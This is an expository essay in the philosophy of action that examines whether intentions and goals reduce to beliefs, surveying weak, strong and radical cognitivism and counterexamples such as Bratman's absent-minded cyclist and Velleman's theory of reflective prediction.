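# Whether intentions and goals reduce to beliefs

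## What would it mean for an intention or a goal to be a belief?

Cognitivism about intention is a family of views in the philosophy of action. On the weakest version, a person who intends to do something must also believe that she will do it. On stronger versions, the intention is that belief, and on the strongest, every state that moves people to act, including desire, is a belief. Opponents hold that intentions and desires are distinct kinds of mental state that cannot be reduced to beliefs.

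On Monday Ana notices that she is almost out of food and decides to go shopping on Wednesday. She desires full cupboards, and she believes that the shop opens on Wednesdays and that a trip there will fill them. She now also intends to go, meaning that she is settled on going. And she has gained the belief that she will go shopping on Wednesday, since she would sincerely say so if asked. The dispute is over whether this new belief is a by-product of her intention, a part of it, or the intention itself.

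### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief explains that a person can believe something without thinking about it, and that the word does not imply doubt. People believe, for example, that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* defines belief more precisely, as representing something as true in such a way that one is in error if it is not true. This excludes assumptions made for the sake of argument, which can be false without anyone having made a mistake. A belief also ought to change when the evidence does.

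The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire describes an action-based account, on which a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes likely to bring about the thing desired. Wanting to do something doesn't settle whether to do it. Ana can reasonably want both to go shopping on Wednesday and to spend the whole day at home, but she can't sensibly be settled on doing both.

"Goal" is a broader term than "intention" and applies to people, animals and machines. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, so strictly it is not a mental state. The claim that goals are beliefs is shorthand for the claim that whatever state directs the behaviour is a belief, such as an expectation that the outcome will come about.

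The usual picture of how these states produce action is called Humean, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Law calls it "pretty standard" in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. Humeans strictly separate beliefs from desires and hold that beliefs cannot motivate action on their own. On this view, whatever Ana believed about shops and cupboards, she would not be moved to leave the sofa unless she also wanted something. If she wanted food, she would also need a belief about where to find it before she went anywhere in particular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, most philosophers now take such a belief-desire pair to be both the cause of the action and the reason for it, largely because of Donald Davidson's influence.

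Intention has no obvious place in this picture, and Davidson at first gave it none. Kieran Setiya recounts the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). In 1963 Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which she did it" redescribes the action in terms of the belief and desire behind it, and doesn't refer to a state of mind. By 1978 he had changed his mind, because people can intend things they have taken no step towards. Someone may intend to review a book she hasn't opened, and then there is no action to redescribe. Most philosophers have since treated intention as a mental state. A minority, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), still disagree and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little one has done so far.

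If intention is a mental state, it could be a kind of desire, a kind of belief, a combination of the two, or something else. Philosophers have defended each of these views, and their arguments rely mostly on two tools.

### Direction of fit and functional role

One tool is direction of fit, which concerns whether a state of mind or the world should change when the two do not match. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain it with an intention like Ana's. On Monday evening she has not yet gone shopping. If she believed that she had, the fact that she hasn't would be a reason to drop the belief. It is no reason to drop her intention, because she will make the world match it by going on Wednesday. They compare a belief to a sketch of a finished building, which is wrong if it differs from the building, and an intention to an architect's blueprint, which the builders have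 to make the building match. In terms John Searle introduced, beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, while desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit.

The metaphor is easier to grasp than to explain precisely. *A State of Besire* (2021), named for a supposed state that is both belief and desire, distinguishes two readings. On Michael Smith's causal reading, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to survive. When Ana opens the cupboard and sees no rice, she stops believing that there is rice but still wants some. Other philosophers prefer a reading on which the two states differ in what counts as getting things right. Anscombe made a point of this sort. If Ana simply fails to go on Wednesday, and not because of a false belief about the shop or the bus, her mistake is in what she did, not in what she judged.

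The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Direction of Fit* (2013) notes that some philosophers have hoped to base Hume's claim on this contrast, because if a belief only has to match the world, it is hard to see how a belief alone could get anyone to change the world. The same reasoning is a problem for the view that intentions are beliefs. If they are, then either the contrast does not divide states of mind as cleanly as it seems to, or people first hold some beliefs and then make them true.

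The other tool is functional role, meaning what causes a state and what the state causes in turn. For example, a glance out of the window causes someone to believe that it is raining. This belief causes further beliefs, such as that the pavement will be wet, and, together with a desire to stay dry, causes the person to take an umbrella. Describing a state this way leaves open what sort of thing fills the role, just as many different devices can serve as a mousetrap.

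Most theorists follow Michael Bratman in assigning two roles to intention. Bratman himself regards intentions as parts of plans and as irreducible to beliefs or desires. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff 2023) describes the two roles. First, an intention controls conduct by prompting its holder to act as intended when she thinks the time is right. Even Ana's strongest desire would not guarantee this, because a desire need not involve any commitment to act. Second, an intention prompts planning. If Ana believes that she will get to the shop only if she arranges a lift today, her intention puts her under rational pressure to arrange one or give up the trip. Bratman adds that people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, so Ana need not decide again on Tuesday.

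In terms of functional role, the question is whether a belief could both prompt someone to act and lead them to work out how. Plenty of beliefs about one's own future do neither. If the forecast is bad, Ana believes that she will get wet on Wednesday, but she foresees this without intending it. Her belief does not prompt her to get wet or to work out how she will manage it. Anyone who says that her intention to go shopping is a belief must explain how it differs from her belief that she will get wet.

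### From weak to radical cognitivism

The mildest claim, weak cognitivism, is that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. Clark accepts this but denies that the intention is even partly a belief. By analogy, a planet must orbit a star to be a planet, but the star is not part of the planet. Intending may likewise require believing, even though the intention and the belief are distinct. Clark distinguishes them because if Ana intends to go but never does, her belief that she would go is false, whereas her intention is merely unfulfilled.

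A somewhat stronger claim is that belief is part of intending. Setiya reports that, on Robert Audi's 1973 account, to intend an action is to believe that one will perform it and to have a desire that guides one towards it. Wayne Davis objected that the belief and the desire might be unrelated. He proposed that a person who intends to act must believe that she will, and must believe this because she wants to act.

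In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler (2018) defend strong cognitivism, the view that an intention is simply a belief about what one will do, held on the basis of practical reasoning, with no separate ingredient. They borrow an example from Anscombe. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may not have studied enough and be drawing the likely conclusion, or may mean to fail, perhaps to impress someone. In both cases, the student believes that they will fail. The unprepared student's belief rests on theoretical reasoning, which works from evidence to what is or will be the case. The other student's belief rests on practical reasoning, which settles what to do based on what would make an action worthwhile, and for Marušić and Schwenkler that is enough to make it an intention.

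Cognitivists who reduce intentions but not desires to beliefs still treat practical reasoning as a distinct form of thought. Ratoff's radical cognitivism does not, because it holds that desires are beliefs too, that deciding what to do is a way of predicting what one will do, and that only the rules for belief govern any of this. Anti-cognitivists such as Bratman and Sarah Paul deny even that a person who intends to act must believe that she will.

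Setiya cautions against taking the slogan "intention is belief" too literally. He doubts anyone thinks that intending to act is nothing more than believing a certain proposition. People can expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word without intending to. Cognitivists usually mean that believing is part of intending, and that some further condition is needed. Marušić and Schwenkler find that condition in the belief's grounds, while Gilbert Harman, in his later work, found it in the belief's power to guide action. Some would say instead that Ana's particular intention and her particular belief are the same state, though Setiya is not sure that talk of particular states in this sense is coherent.

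Ratoff, writing after the latest revision of Setiya's article, comes close to being the exception. Ratoff does not use desires or practical reasoning as separate resources, and instead explains the difference between an intention and other beliefs by what the person believes. Ana's belief about the rain is just that she will get wet, while her intention is the belief that she will go shopping as a result of this very belief. Harman, Setiya and David Velleman had already used beliefs of this kind, which Velleman called reflective predictions, in their own accounts of intention.

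### Reduction and elimination

None of these philosophers denies that intentions exist. Reducing one thing to another means saying what it is, whereas eliminating it means denying that it exists. Chemists reduced water to molecules of hydrogen and oxygen, but they eliminated phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were supposed to give off. Ratoff is explicit that radical cognitivism reduces intentions and desires to beliefs rather than eliminating them.

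Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist about the mind, argued in 1981 that the everyday theory of beliefs and desires is "radically false" and that a completed neuroscience will replace it. He complained that the theory explains nothing about sleep, mental illness or creative imagination, that it has stagnated, and that it shows no sign of fitting with the rest of science. If he is right, cognitivism is false, along with every other theory that requires beliefs to be real.

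The boundary is less clear than the chemical examples suggest. Stephen Stich, once an eliminativist, looked for principles to decide when investigators had been wrong about a thing and when there was no such thing, and came to doubt that such principles exist. This matters for radical cognitivism in particular. If the beliefs that Ratoff describes could not control conduct and prompt planning, a critic could fairly reply that Ratoff was no longer describing intentions. Ratoff accepts that any adequate theory of intention must account for both roles.

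### What depends on the answer

The most general attraction of the reduction is its simplicity. If Ratoff is right, one kind of state, governed by one set of rules, explains everything people do, and there is no need for a second basic form of reasoning. Ratoff concedes that this simplicity is no advantage unless the reduction works.

Cognitivism may explain how people know what they are doing. A neighbour who sees Ana walking down the road with a shopping bag has to work out where she is going, but Ana doesn't have to. Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions without observation or inference from evidence. Acting intentionally does seem closely connected to being aware of what one is doing. In an example of Setiya's that Clark repeats, a man who has no idea that his humming of Beethoven's Ninth is driving his wife crazy cannot be driving her crazy intentionally. On the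 cognitivist view, an intention is a belief about what one is doing, or brings such a belief with it, and in good conditions that belief can amount to knowledge.

Whether intentions are beliefs also affects how we explain the rules of practical rationality. Suppose Ana intends to go shopping on Wednesday and intends to spend all of Wednesday with a friend in another town, but believes she cannot do both. *Why Cognitivism?* (Levy 2018) describes how cognitivists explain her mistake. If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, Ana believes that she will shop, that she will be away all day, and that she will not do both. These beliefs cannot all be true, so her mistake is having inconsistent beliefs. Cognitivists hope to explain means-end coherence in the same way, which is the requirement to intend the means one believes necessary to an end one intends, or else give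 up the end or the belief.

Such explanations would be welcome, because philosophers disagree about why anyone should care whether her intentions cohere, but they would not end the disagreement. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that some philosophers regard all requirements of coherence as a myth, including those on belief. A cognitivist would therefore have one puzzle instead of two, but would still have to explain why anyone should care whether her beliefs cohere.

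Levy thinks cognitivism provides none of these benefits. He examines the standard arguments for it and finds no good reason to accept even the weak version. The stronger versions all include the weak one, so if people can intend to do something without believing they will do it, every form of cognitivism is false.

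## Does intending to do something require believing that you will do it?

A person who says he intends to do something and then adds that he may not do it can sound confused. Paul Grice, who held that intending requires believing, illustrated this in 1971 with a dialogue that Levy quotes in *Why Cognitivism?*. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When his friend tells him he will enjoy it, he replies that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend protests that he should have said from the start that he intended to go if he could. Weak cognitivism explains the protest, because if intending to go entails believing that one will go, the man's second remark took back part of what his first conveyed.

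### Evidence from speech and planning

Elizabeth Anscombe noted that people often announce an intention without mentioning their state of mind. Ana can say "I'm going to go shopping on Wednesday" to announce an intention, and she could use the same sentence to state a belief about her week. Marušić and Schwenkler regard assertion as the expression of belief, so they take this habit as evidence that the intention is a belief. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero reports David Velleman's observation that "I am going to go, but I don't believe that I will" sounds absurd in much the same way as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", a kind of sentence G. E. Moore made famous.

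Another argument that intending requires believing is based on planning. Suppose Petra intends to spend part of February in Paris. She will ask her friends to meet her there, and if she books a bicycle tour, it will go to Versailles and not around Long Island. Marušić and Schwenkler find this puzzling unless she believes she will be in Paris.

They also point to how people answer questions about their own future. Suppose a friend who hopes to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. Daniel answers by deciding whether to go, considering whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he owes it to the couple, rather than by estimating the odds. They think the simplest explanation is that deciding to go and coming to believe that he will go are the same event. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible and claim only that theirs is the best.

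Grice's evidence is the least secure. Marušić and Schwenkler are committed cognitivists, but even they don't find the concert-goer's remark odd. They see nothing wrong with saying "I intend to go, but I am not sure I will", because they think "I intend" often works as a hedge, just as "I believe it's raining" commits a speaker to less than "It's raining" does.

### Levy's rival explanations

Levy thinks each of these facts can be explained without assuming that intention entails belief. People also use "I am going to" for other attitudes, as when a five-year-old voices a wish by saying "I am going to be prime minister." And some sentences that look like reports may voice a state of mind directly, as a groan voices pain. "I'd like an espresso" is a plausible example, and "I'm going to go shopping" might be another. Levy does not try to prove this, only to show that nobody can take for granted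 that people express intentions by asserting that something will happen.

Suppose that when a speaker says she intends to do something, her hearer will expect her to believe that she will do it. Donald Davidson suggested that this expectation may arise from her saying so and not from the intention itself. In Grice's terms, the belief would be a conversational implicature, something a speaker leads her hearer to assume although it doesn't strictly follow from what she says.

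Levy proposes two tests of whether intention entails belief. Moore's sentence is as absurd to think as to say, so if intention entails belief, deciding to do something without believing that one will do it should be equally absurd. Yet Anscombe herself described a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, and who is determined not to. His state of mind is unhappy, but not obviously absurd. The second test is whether a speaker who states an intention can cancel the suggestion that they believe they will succeed. It seems they can, since "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it" sounds fine.

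The second test is weaker than the first because it works only with "I intend". Levy grants that "I am going to scale this mountain but I don't believe I'll make it" may sound wrong, and attributes this to its resemblance to Moore's sentence. Marušić and Schwenkler would expect this difference, since they think "I intend" signals something less than a full intention.

Levy distinguishes other people's plans from one's own. If Velleman tells his friends that he will be in Chicago on Tuesday, they can rely on what he told them. For his own purposes, he only needs to believe there is a reasonable chance he will be there, which is enough for tentative plans. This seems to fit how people book hotels, since someone who is unsure of going pays extra for a room she can cancel. Marušić and Schwenkler say much the same about Petra when she fears an airline strike. Firm plans seem to require firm beliefs,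 but it doesn't follow that every intention does.

The remaining argument for cognitivism is that it explains how people know what they are doing without observing themselves. Levy replies that this knowledge, if it exists, depends on features of ongoing action. A woman reading a newspaper on the sofa can still be making bread, because she is waiting for the dough to rise. A pilot can be flying to Nepal even if the plane will crash on the way. Beliefs about what one is doing are therefore hard to falsify. Ana's belief that she will go shopping on Wednesday is easier to falsify, because she may forget or change her mind by then. The cognitivist explanation wrongly implies that she has the same kind of knowledge about Wednesday as about what she is doing now.

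All this leaves weak cognitivism without support but doesn't show that it is false, and Levy recommends suspending judgement. Refuting it would require an example of someone who intends to do something but does not believe that he will.

### The copier, the cyclist and the log

In Davidson's proposed counterexample, a man presses hard on a stack of paper and carbon sheets because he intends to make ten copies of what he is writing. He doubts the impression is reaching the bottom sheet, so he does not believe he is making ten copies. If all ten come out legible, he still seems to have made them intentionally.

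In Michael Bratman's proposed example of intention without belief, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home but does not believe that he will, because he knows that he tends to go on "automatic pilot" once he starts pedalling. Brunero adds the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch but does not believe that he will manage it.

Each of these men is unsure whether he will succeed, but none believes that he will fail. Accepting the cases therefore only requires accepting that someone can intend to do something while unsure whether he will do it. The copier and the log-lifter are unsure whether their efforts will work, while the cyclist is unsure whether he will make the effort at all.

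Some philosophers deny that the copier lacks the relevant belief. As Kieran Setiya explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a man can know he is making ten carbon copies without being sure that they are all going through the first time. This is plausible if he can check the bottom sheet and press again, but less so if he has only one chance. Setiya offers a harder example, in which a patient recovering from paralysis tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic. He may be clenching it intentionally with no idea whether his hand is moving.

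### Do they only intend to try?

Gilbert Harman replied that people in these situations intend only to try. The log-lifter intends to try to lift the log and believes that he will try, so his intention matches his belief.

Brunero points out that "I intend to try to lift it" is often just a cautious way of saying that one intends to lift it, and a cognitivist who accepts that reading has given up the thesis. Harman therefore needs the man to intend to try to lift the log without intending to lift it. But then a man who strains at the log and fails to move it has done everything he intended, which he would probably deny.

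Harman could appeal to how people talk about lucky successes. A golfer who sinks a very difficult putt and says "I intended to make that" seems to be bragging. Brunero notes that she can remove this impression by adding that she didn't think she would make it. It would also be strange for her to say that she had no intention of making it.

The cyclist is a worse problem for Harman. Richard Holton, quoted by Levy, remarked that the cyclist doesn't doubt that he could get into the bookstore, as he might if it were under siege. He can easily stop if he remembers, but if he forgets, he won't even try, so any doubt about whether he will stop is also a doubt about whether he will try to stop. Replacing "stop" with "try to stop" therefore produces the same counterexample. He might form a separate intention to try to remember, but he still intends to stop.

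### Does "intend" have two meanings?

Velleman, developing another suggestion of Harman's, proposed that "intend" is ambiguous. It can describe a plan, whose outcome the agent regards as settled once he has finished deliberating, or a goal, which he has decided to pursue without regarding its attainment as settled. Only planning to do something requires believing that you will do it. The log-lifter has the goal of lifting the log but does not plan on lifting it.

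That description fits the log-lifter and avoids the absurd result that he is content merely to strain. It fits the cyclist less well. He is unsure that he will stop, so Velleman must say that stopping is only his goal. Yet he has finished deliberating, chosen a time and a route, and perhaps turned down an invitation that would have kept him from going. He has done everything a planner does except predict success. If planning is defined as requiring confidence, weak cognitivism becomes true of plans by definition, and no example could count against it.

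This kind of reply also faces a general objection. Bratman once distinguished intending to do something from merely endeavouring to do it, to deal with a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that such distinctions introduce more states that closely resemble intentions without making clear what unites them. Brunero adds that neither Harman's reply nor Velleman's helps cognitivists who want to explain why people must intend the means to their ends.

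### Partial intentions and degrees of confidence

Beliefs can be more or less firm, and perhaps intentions can be too. Holton developed a notion of partial intention, in which a person has a tentative plan and keeps others in case it fails. He interprets the cyclist much as Bratman does, and did not use the notion to defend cognitivism. Marušić and Schwenkler, however, argue that in every supposed counterexample a partial intention comes with an equally partial belief.

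They distinguish weak intentions from conditional ones. Annie intends to go to a party but is open to staying at home and watching Netflix. Her intention is weak because she hasn't completely made up her mind, and so is her belief that she will go. Petra, by contrast, may be fully resolved to fly to Paris, but only under certain conditions. Using a notation of Luca Ferrero's, they write the full form of an intention as:

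x intends to [PRE P₁, P₂ … Pₘ] (φ IF C₁, C₂ … Cₙ)

Here φ is the action, the Ps are preconditions without which x could not perform it, and the Cs are conditions without which x would choose not to. A strike would prevent Petra from flying, so the absence of a strike is one of the Ps. If she had the flu, she could still board the plane but would choose not to, so not having the flu is one of the Cs. She intends to fly if there is no strike and she is well, and she firmly believes that she will fly in those circumstances.

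On this account, the cyclist intends to stop provided that his memory doesn't fail him, and he believes that he will stop if it doesn't. Similarly, a good but imperfect basketball player intends to make a free throw provided that he doesn't shoot it wrongly.

This works better for strikes than for lapses. If a strike grounds Petra's plane, we can reasonably say that her intention never applied to that situation. But a player who misses because he shot badly, or a cyclist who rides past the bookstore where he meant to stop, has failed to do what he intended. If shooting well were a precondition of the player's intention, his bad shot would mean only that the intention didn't apply. The matching belief is also nearly trivial, since almost anyone can believe that he will make a shot if he shoots well.

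In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya suggests instead that a person who forms an intention becomes more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be. Suppose the cyclist would have put his chance of stopping at 5 per cent before he decided to stop, and now puts it at 60 per cent. He doesn't outright believe that he will stop, but his decision has made him more confident that he will.

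This fits the cases well, but Levy objects that the claimed benefits of cognitivism all depend on outright belief. One was explaining what is wrong with Ana's intending both to go shopping on Wednesday and to spend the whole day out of town. If she gives each a 40 per cent chance, her expectations are consistent, so her mistake must lie elsewhere. An opponent of cognitivism can also accept that people become more confident that they will do something when they form an intention to do it. Anyone who knows that she usually does what she decides to do has evidence, once she has decided, that she will do it. Her confidence could then result from her intention without being part of it.

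### Clark's directive beliefs

Clark accepts Bratman's description of the cyclist but tries to keep the requirement of belief. He distinguishes two ways of answering a question about one's own future. Suppose the fictional boxer Maggie Fitzgerald looks at her record against an opponent and concludes that she will go down in the third round. Her answer is receptive, because she is trying to find out what will happen. If a gambler instead offers her money to lose, and she decides that she will go down in the third round, her answer is directive, because she is settling what will happen.

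Clark argues that intending requires a directive answer. If Ana is still making up her mind about Wednesday, she does not yet intend to go. Once she has answered "I will", she is in error if she then doesn't go, and on Clark's definition of belief, that is enough for her to believe that she will go. The cyclist also believes, in the directive way, that he will stop, but he has no receptive answer to the question of whether he will.

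This belief does not come from an inference. Grice thought that a person who "wills" to do something infers from her willing that she will do it. Clark replies with the example of an employee who longs to tell off his boss, knows that he lacks self-control, and concludes that sooner or later he will do it. The employee predicts from his urge that he will scold his boss, but he doesn't intend to. Sarah Paul objects that without such an inference the belief would have no support. Clark answers that the advantages of an action support a directive belief, just as the gambler's money supports Maggie's belief.

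Believing that you will do something is not enough for intending to do it, either. Clark borrows Paul's case of Anna, who decides to end a love affair although anyone who knew her well could tell that she wouldn't even try. In his view, she believes that she will end it but does not intend to, because she was never really going to. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that she doesn't fully believe that she will end it either, since she would not plan around it, but Clark sees no sign of uncertainty in her.

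Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* shows that being about to do something and having a directive belief that one will do it are not quite enough for intending to do it. Suppose Maggie accepts a bribe to go down in the third round. She will lose her nerve, but she will go down in that round anyway because she isn't good enough. She satisfies both conditions without really intending to fall. As a friendly amendment, Schwenkler adds that her reasons for deciding to fall must also be the reasons why she is going to fall.

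Whether Clark has saved weak cognitivism depends on whether a directive answer counts as a belief. The cyclist said all along that he might forget. If he does forget, it is strange to tell him that he was wrong about whether he would stop. Clark compares him to someone with a hunch that a coin will land heads, who is wrong if it lands tails even if she had little confidence. But a hunch is a guess about how things will turn out, and the cyclist has declined to guess. Beliefs also ought to change when the evidence does, but his directive answer can stay the same while the evidence leaves him undecided. An anti-cognitivist could accept nearly everything Clark says about directive answers and call them decisions instead of beliefs.

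### Ordinary usage and what the cases settle

Much of this argument relies on what sounds right, so it helps to know what non-philosophers think. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) ran three experiments on whether someone can intend an outcome he believes to be impossible. Participants firmly accepted that he can. This goes well beyond the case of the cyclist, who thinks he may well stop. It also conflicts with Davidson, who rejected weak cognitivism but held that nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible.

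The experiments count against any claim that the everyday meaning of "intend" includes an expectation of success. They threaten Velleman's view less, because he can say that the participants were thinking of goals. Philosophers who want to know which state controls conduct and prompts planning may not mind if the everyday word covers several states.

The cyclist matters most to them because his intention does both jobs even though his evidence leaves him unable to say whether he will stop. So someone can intend to do something without an outright, ordinary evidence-based belief that they will do it. A cognitivist can still hold that intending involves another kind of belief, one that comes from deciding and can coexist with doubt. She then has to explain how such a belief could make the cyclist turn off at the bookstore.

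## How can a belief about what you will do make you do it?

On the strong cognitivist's view, Anscombe's two students, one who is unprepared and one who means to fail, both believe "I am going to fail this exam". But the unprepared student may stay up all night revising, while the other will leave questions blank and, if the paper turns out to be easy, take care to get the answers wrong. A cognitivist has to explain how the two beliefs differ and why only one of them moves the student to make it true.

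Wayne Davis proposes that a person who intends to act believes that she will because she wants to. This distinguishes intending to act from merely predicting that one will, but it doesn't explain how the belief could lead to the action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the desire causes the action on this account, and the belief only reflects what is happening, as a speedometer shows the speed that the engine produces. If intention is a belief, the belief has to help bring about the action.

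*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) describes a case in which being certain that you will do something isn't enough to make you do it. Someone pays a team of neuroscientists to make him decide, through a chip in his brain, to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One morning, before 7:30, he notices the dreary weather and the warm coffee, loses his resolve and settles on the couch. Because he trusts the scientists, he remains certain that he will soon be walking, but this certainty doesn't get him off the couch. To walk intentionally, he still has to decide to, and Hieronymi argues that predicting a decision, however confidently, is not the same as making it.

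### Beliefs about their own effects

The man on the couch may not have quite the right belief, since he thinks that he will walk because the scientists will change his mind. Harman, Setiya and Velleman base their accounts on reflective predictions, in which the belief represents itself as the cause of the action. A person who intends to walk believes that she will walk because of this very belief.

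This separates the two students, since the unprepared one thinks she will fail because she hasn't studied, but it doesn't separate every forecast from an intention. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, describes an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and realises that this belief is keeping him awake. He believes that he will stay awake as a result of believing it, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. The same is true of a pessimistic actor who expects to fluff his lines and knows that this expectation will make him fluff them.

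A belief can't acquire the power to cause something just by representing itself as the cause. A note with the words "this note will make you stand up" doesn't make anyone stand up. Harman (1986) therefore required that the belief be able to guide and motivate action through practical thought, and Setiya (2007) defended a similar account. The insomniac's belief that he will stay awake keeps him awake by worrying him, but it doesn't guide him, because he takes no steps to stay awake and would be glad to fall asleep. Ana's belief that she will go to the shop guides her, because it leads her to look up the bus times and to find another way there if the bus doesn't come.

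This is a sensible way to distinguish intentions from other beliefs, but it comes close to restating what an intention does. Someone who asks why Ana's belief guides her, when many beliefs about the future guide nobody, learns only that hers is the kind that does. Anti-cognitivists have little room to complain, since they also hold that intentions control conduct by nature. But the account no longer explains intentions using only mental states that everyone already accepts. Russell, in *Acting as a Reason*, counts Setiya among the philosophers who simply accept that intention is its own kind of mental state, distinct from ordinary beliefs and desires.

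### Velleman and the wish to know what one is doing

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman tries to explain how a belief about what you will do can make you do it. He begins with the fact that people normally know what they are doing and why. Bratman (1999), in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, describes the "spontaneity" that Velleman finds in this knowledge, which does not depend on observing oneself.

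Ana could get true beliefs about her own conduct either by waiting to see what she does or by forming a belief about what she will do and then doing it. According to a 1992 review of *Practical Reflection* in *The Philosophical Review*, Velleman's thesis is that people want to know themselves and satisfy this desire mainly by acting as they expect to.

Suppose Ana wants food but also wants to finish a novel. She would be baffled to find herself walking down the road with no idea what she was doing, and she wants to avoid that, so she waits until she has an idea of what she is about to do. She thinks, "I'm going shopping", which makes sense to her because the cupboards are empty. Now she will understand what she is doing if she goes shopping, but would be puzzled if she drifted back to the novel. Because she wants to understand herself, the belief gives her a further motive to go shopping,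 besides her wish for food, and so causes her to go.

Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, similarly says that an agent makes sure he knows what he is doing by "not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it", and that his thought causes the action because he is inclined to do what he thinks he will do. On the original definition, an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that the agent has because he wants it fulfilled, and that represents itself as such.

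A Humean can accept much of this, because on this account no belief motivates anyone by itself. The desire for self-knowledge motivates people to act, and the belief determines which action it motivates. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim built into the workings of the mind, so people need not want self-knowledge the way they want food. Both versions explain intentions by beliefs without claiming that every motive is a belief.

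Langton (2004) objects in *Intention as Faith* that Velleman's view makes people wrong about why they act. If we asked a shopper whether she was trying not to hurt herself as she moved about, she might say that perhaps she was, though she hadn't realised it. But if we asked whether she put butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing, she would say no, and on Velleman's view she would be mistaken. Velleman's later account weakens this objection. On that account, both an ordinary motive and the person's understanding of her behaviour in light of that motive shape what she does. The shopper is then right that she wanted butter and wrong only to deny that anything else played a part, though on Velleman's view she would make that mistake about nearly everything she does.

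### Tripping over the step

Bratman's objection, which he called the problem of promiscuity, is that the wish for self-knowledge would move people to do far too much. If Ana wants her expectations about herself to come true, it shouldn't matter where they came from. Suppose she believes that she will trip over the step at the shop door. Tripping would confirm her belief just as going shopping would, so she should feel equally drawn to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives the example of someone who believes that he will mispronounce a word. But people with such beliefs aren't inclined to trip or mispronounce the word on purpose.

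Velleman's definition of intention does not answer Bratman's objection. Under that definition, Ana's expectation that she will trip is not an intention, because she doesn't hold it out of a desire to trip. But Bratman's objection is about what her desire for self-knowledge would move her to do, and she has that desire whether or not her expectation counts as an intention.

Velleman could answer that Ana also wants to stay upright, and that this desire is stronger. That would explain why she doesn't trip, but it implies that she is at least slightly tempted to, and that someone who expected to mispronounce a word and didn't mind would go ahead and mispronounce it.

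A better reply draws on what Velleman wrote in 2004, although he was answering other critics there. He holds that an agent wants to know a description of his action that explains why he is performing it, and that a reason against an action is something that would make it hard to understand. His example is buying shoes one doesn't need. If Ana threw herself over the step without any motive, her behaviour would puzzle her more than walking safely into the shop, even though she had expected to trip. Velleman also holds that understanding regulates activity that other motives have already started. Nothing inclines Ana to trip, so her understanding has no such activity to regulate.

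This reply is less effective when the expected behaviour would make perfect sense. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking predicts, from long experience, that he will light a cigarette after dinner. He craves one, so he would easily understand why he smoked it. On Velleman's view, his forecast should then strengthen the craving, just as a decision to smoke would. Gloomy forecasts may sometimes have this effect, but it would be surprising if they generally did. The 1992 reviewer grants that people often act to live up to their beliefs about themselves, but suggests that they do so because of the content of those particular beliefs. A woman who thinks of herself as brave, for example, may act bravely because she values courage. Velleman needs the much stronger claim that people's beliefs about themselves motivate them whatever the content of those beliefs.

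The pessimistic actor, who expects to fluff his lines, raises a different difficulty. His expectation makes him fluff them, he knows that it does, and his failure will make sense to him. Holton explains that Velleman requires the expectation to be motivated by desire to exclude such cases. The actor doesn't want to fluff his lines, so he doesn't intend to.

But suppose the actor secretly wants to fail, because he would like to be rid of the part, and this wish feeds his pessimism. He now seems to meet every condition in the definition, but if his mind goes blank from nerves, he still hasn't fluffed his lines intentionally. Velleman could reply that the expectation caused the failure in the wrong way, through fear instead of through the actor's inclination to do what he thinks he will do. Anyone who explains intentional action by its causes must say something similar. In another of the encyclopedia's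 examples, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention causes the shaking, but he doesn't shake intentionally, and this is true whether or not the intention is a belief.

### Beliefs that come from practical reasoning

Marušić and Schwenkler look for the difference between the two students in the grounds for their beliefs, by asking each why she is going to fail. Both might mention the difficulty of the exam, but it would support their conclusions in different ways. One student would be citing it as a sign that she will fail, and the other as her reason for failing on purpose, to prove a point.

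The second student need not have deliberated. Harman proposed in 1976 that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people can intend to do things spontaneously, for no particular reason. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the question of what the action is for still applies to such a person, even if she answers "For no reason."

A belief about what you will do can rest on a forecast or on a decision, and bad news affects the two differently. If a man forecasts that he will finish a marathon and then learns that the course is much steeper than he thought, he should become less confident. If he has decided to finish, he can respond to the same news by training harder, or by concluding that the race isn't worth it. He has to weaken or revise his belief only if he gets evidence that he cannot finish. Schwenkler also cites Anscombe's remark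 that when a person says she is going to bed at midnight, the proper way to contradict her is to say something like "You won't, for I am going to stop you," not to reply that she never keeps such resolutions.

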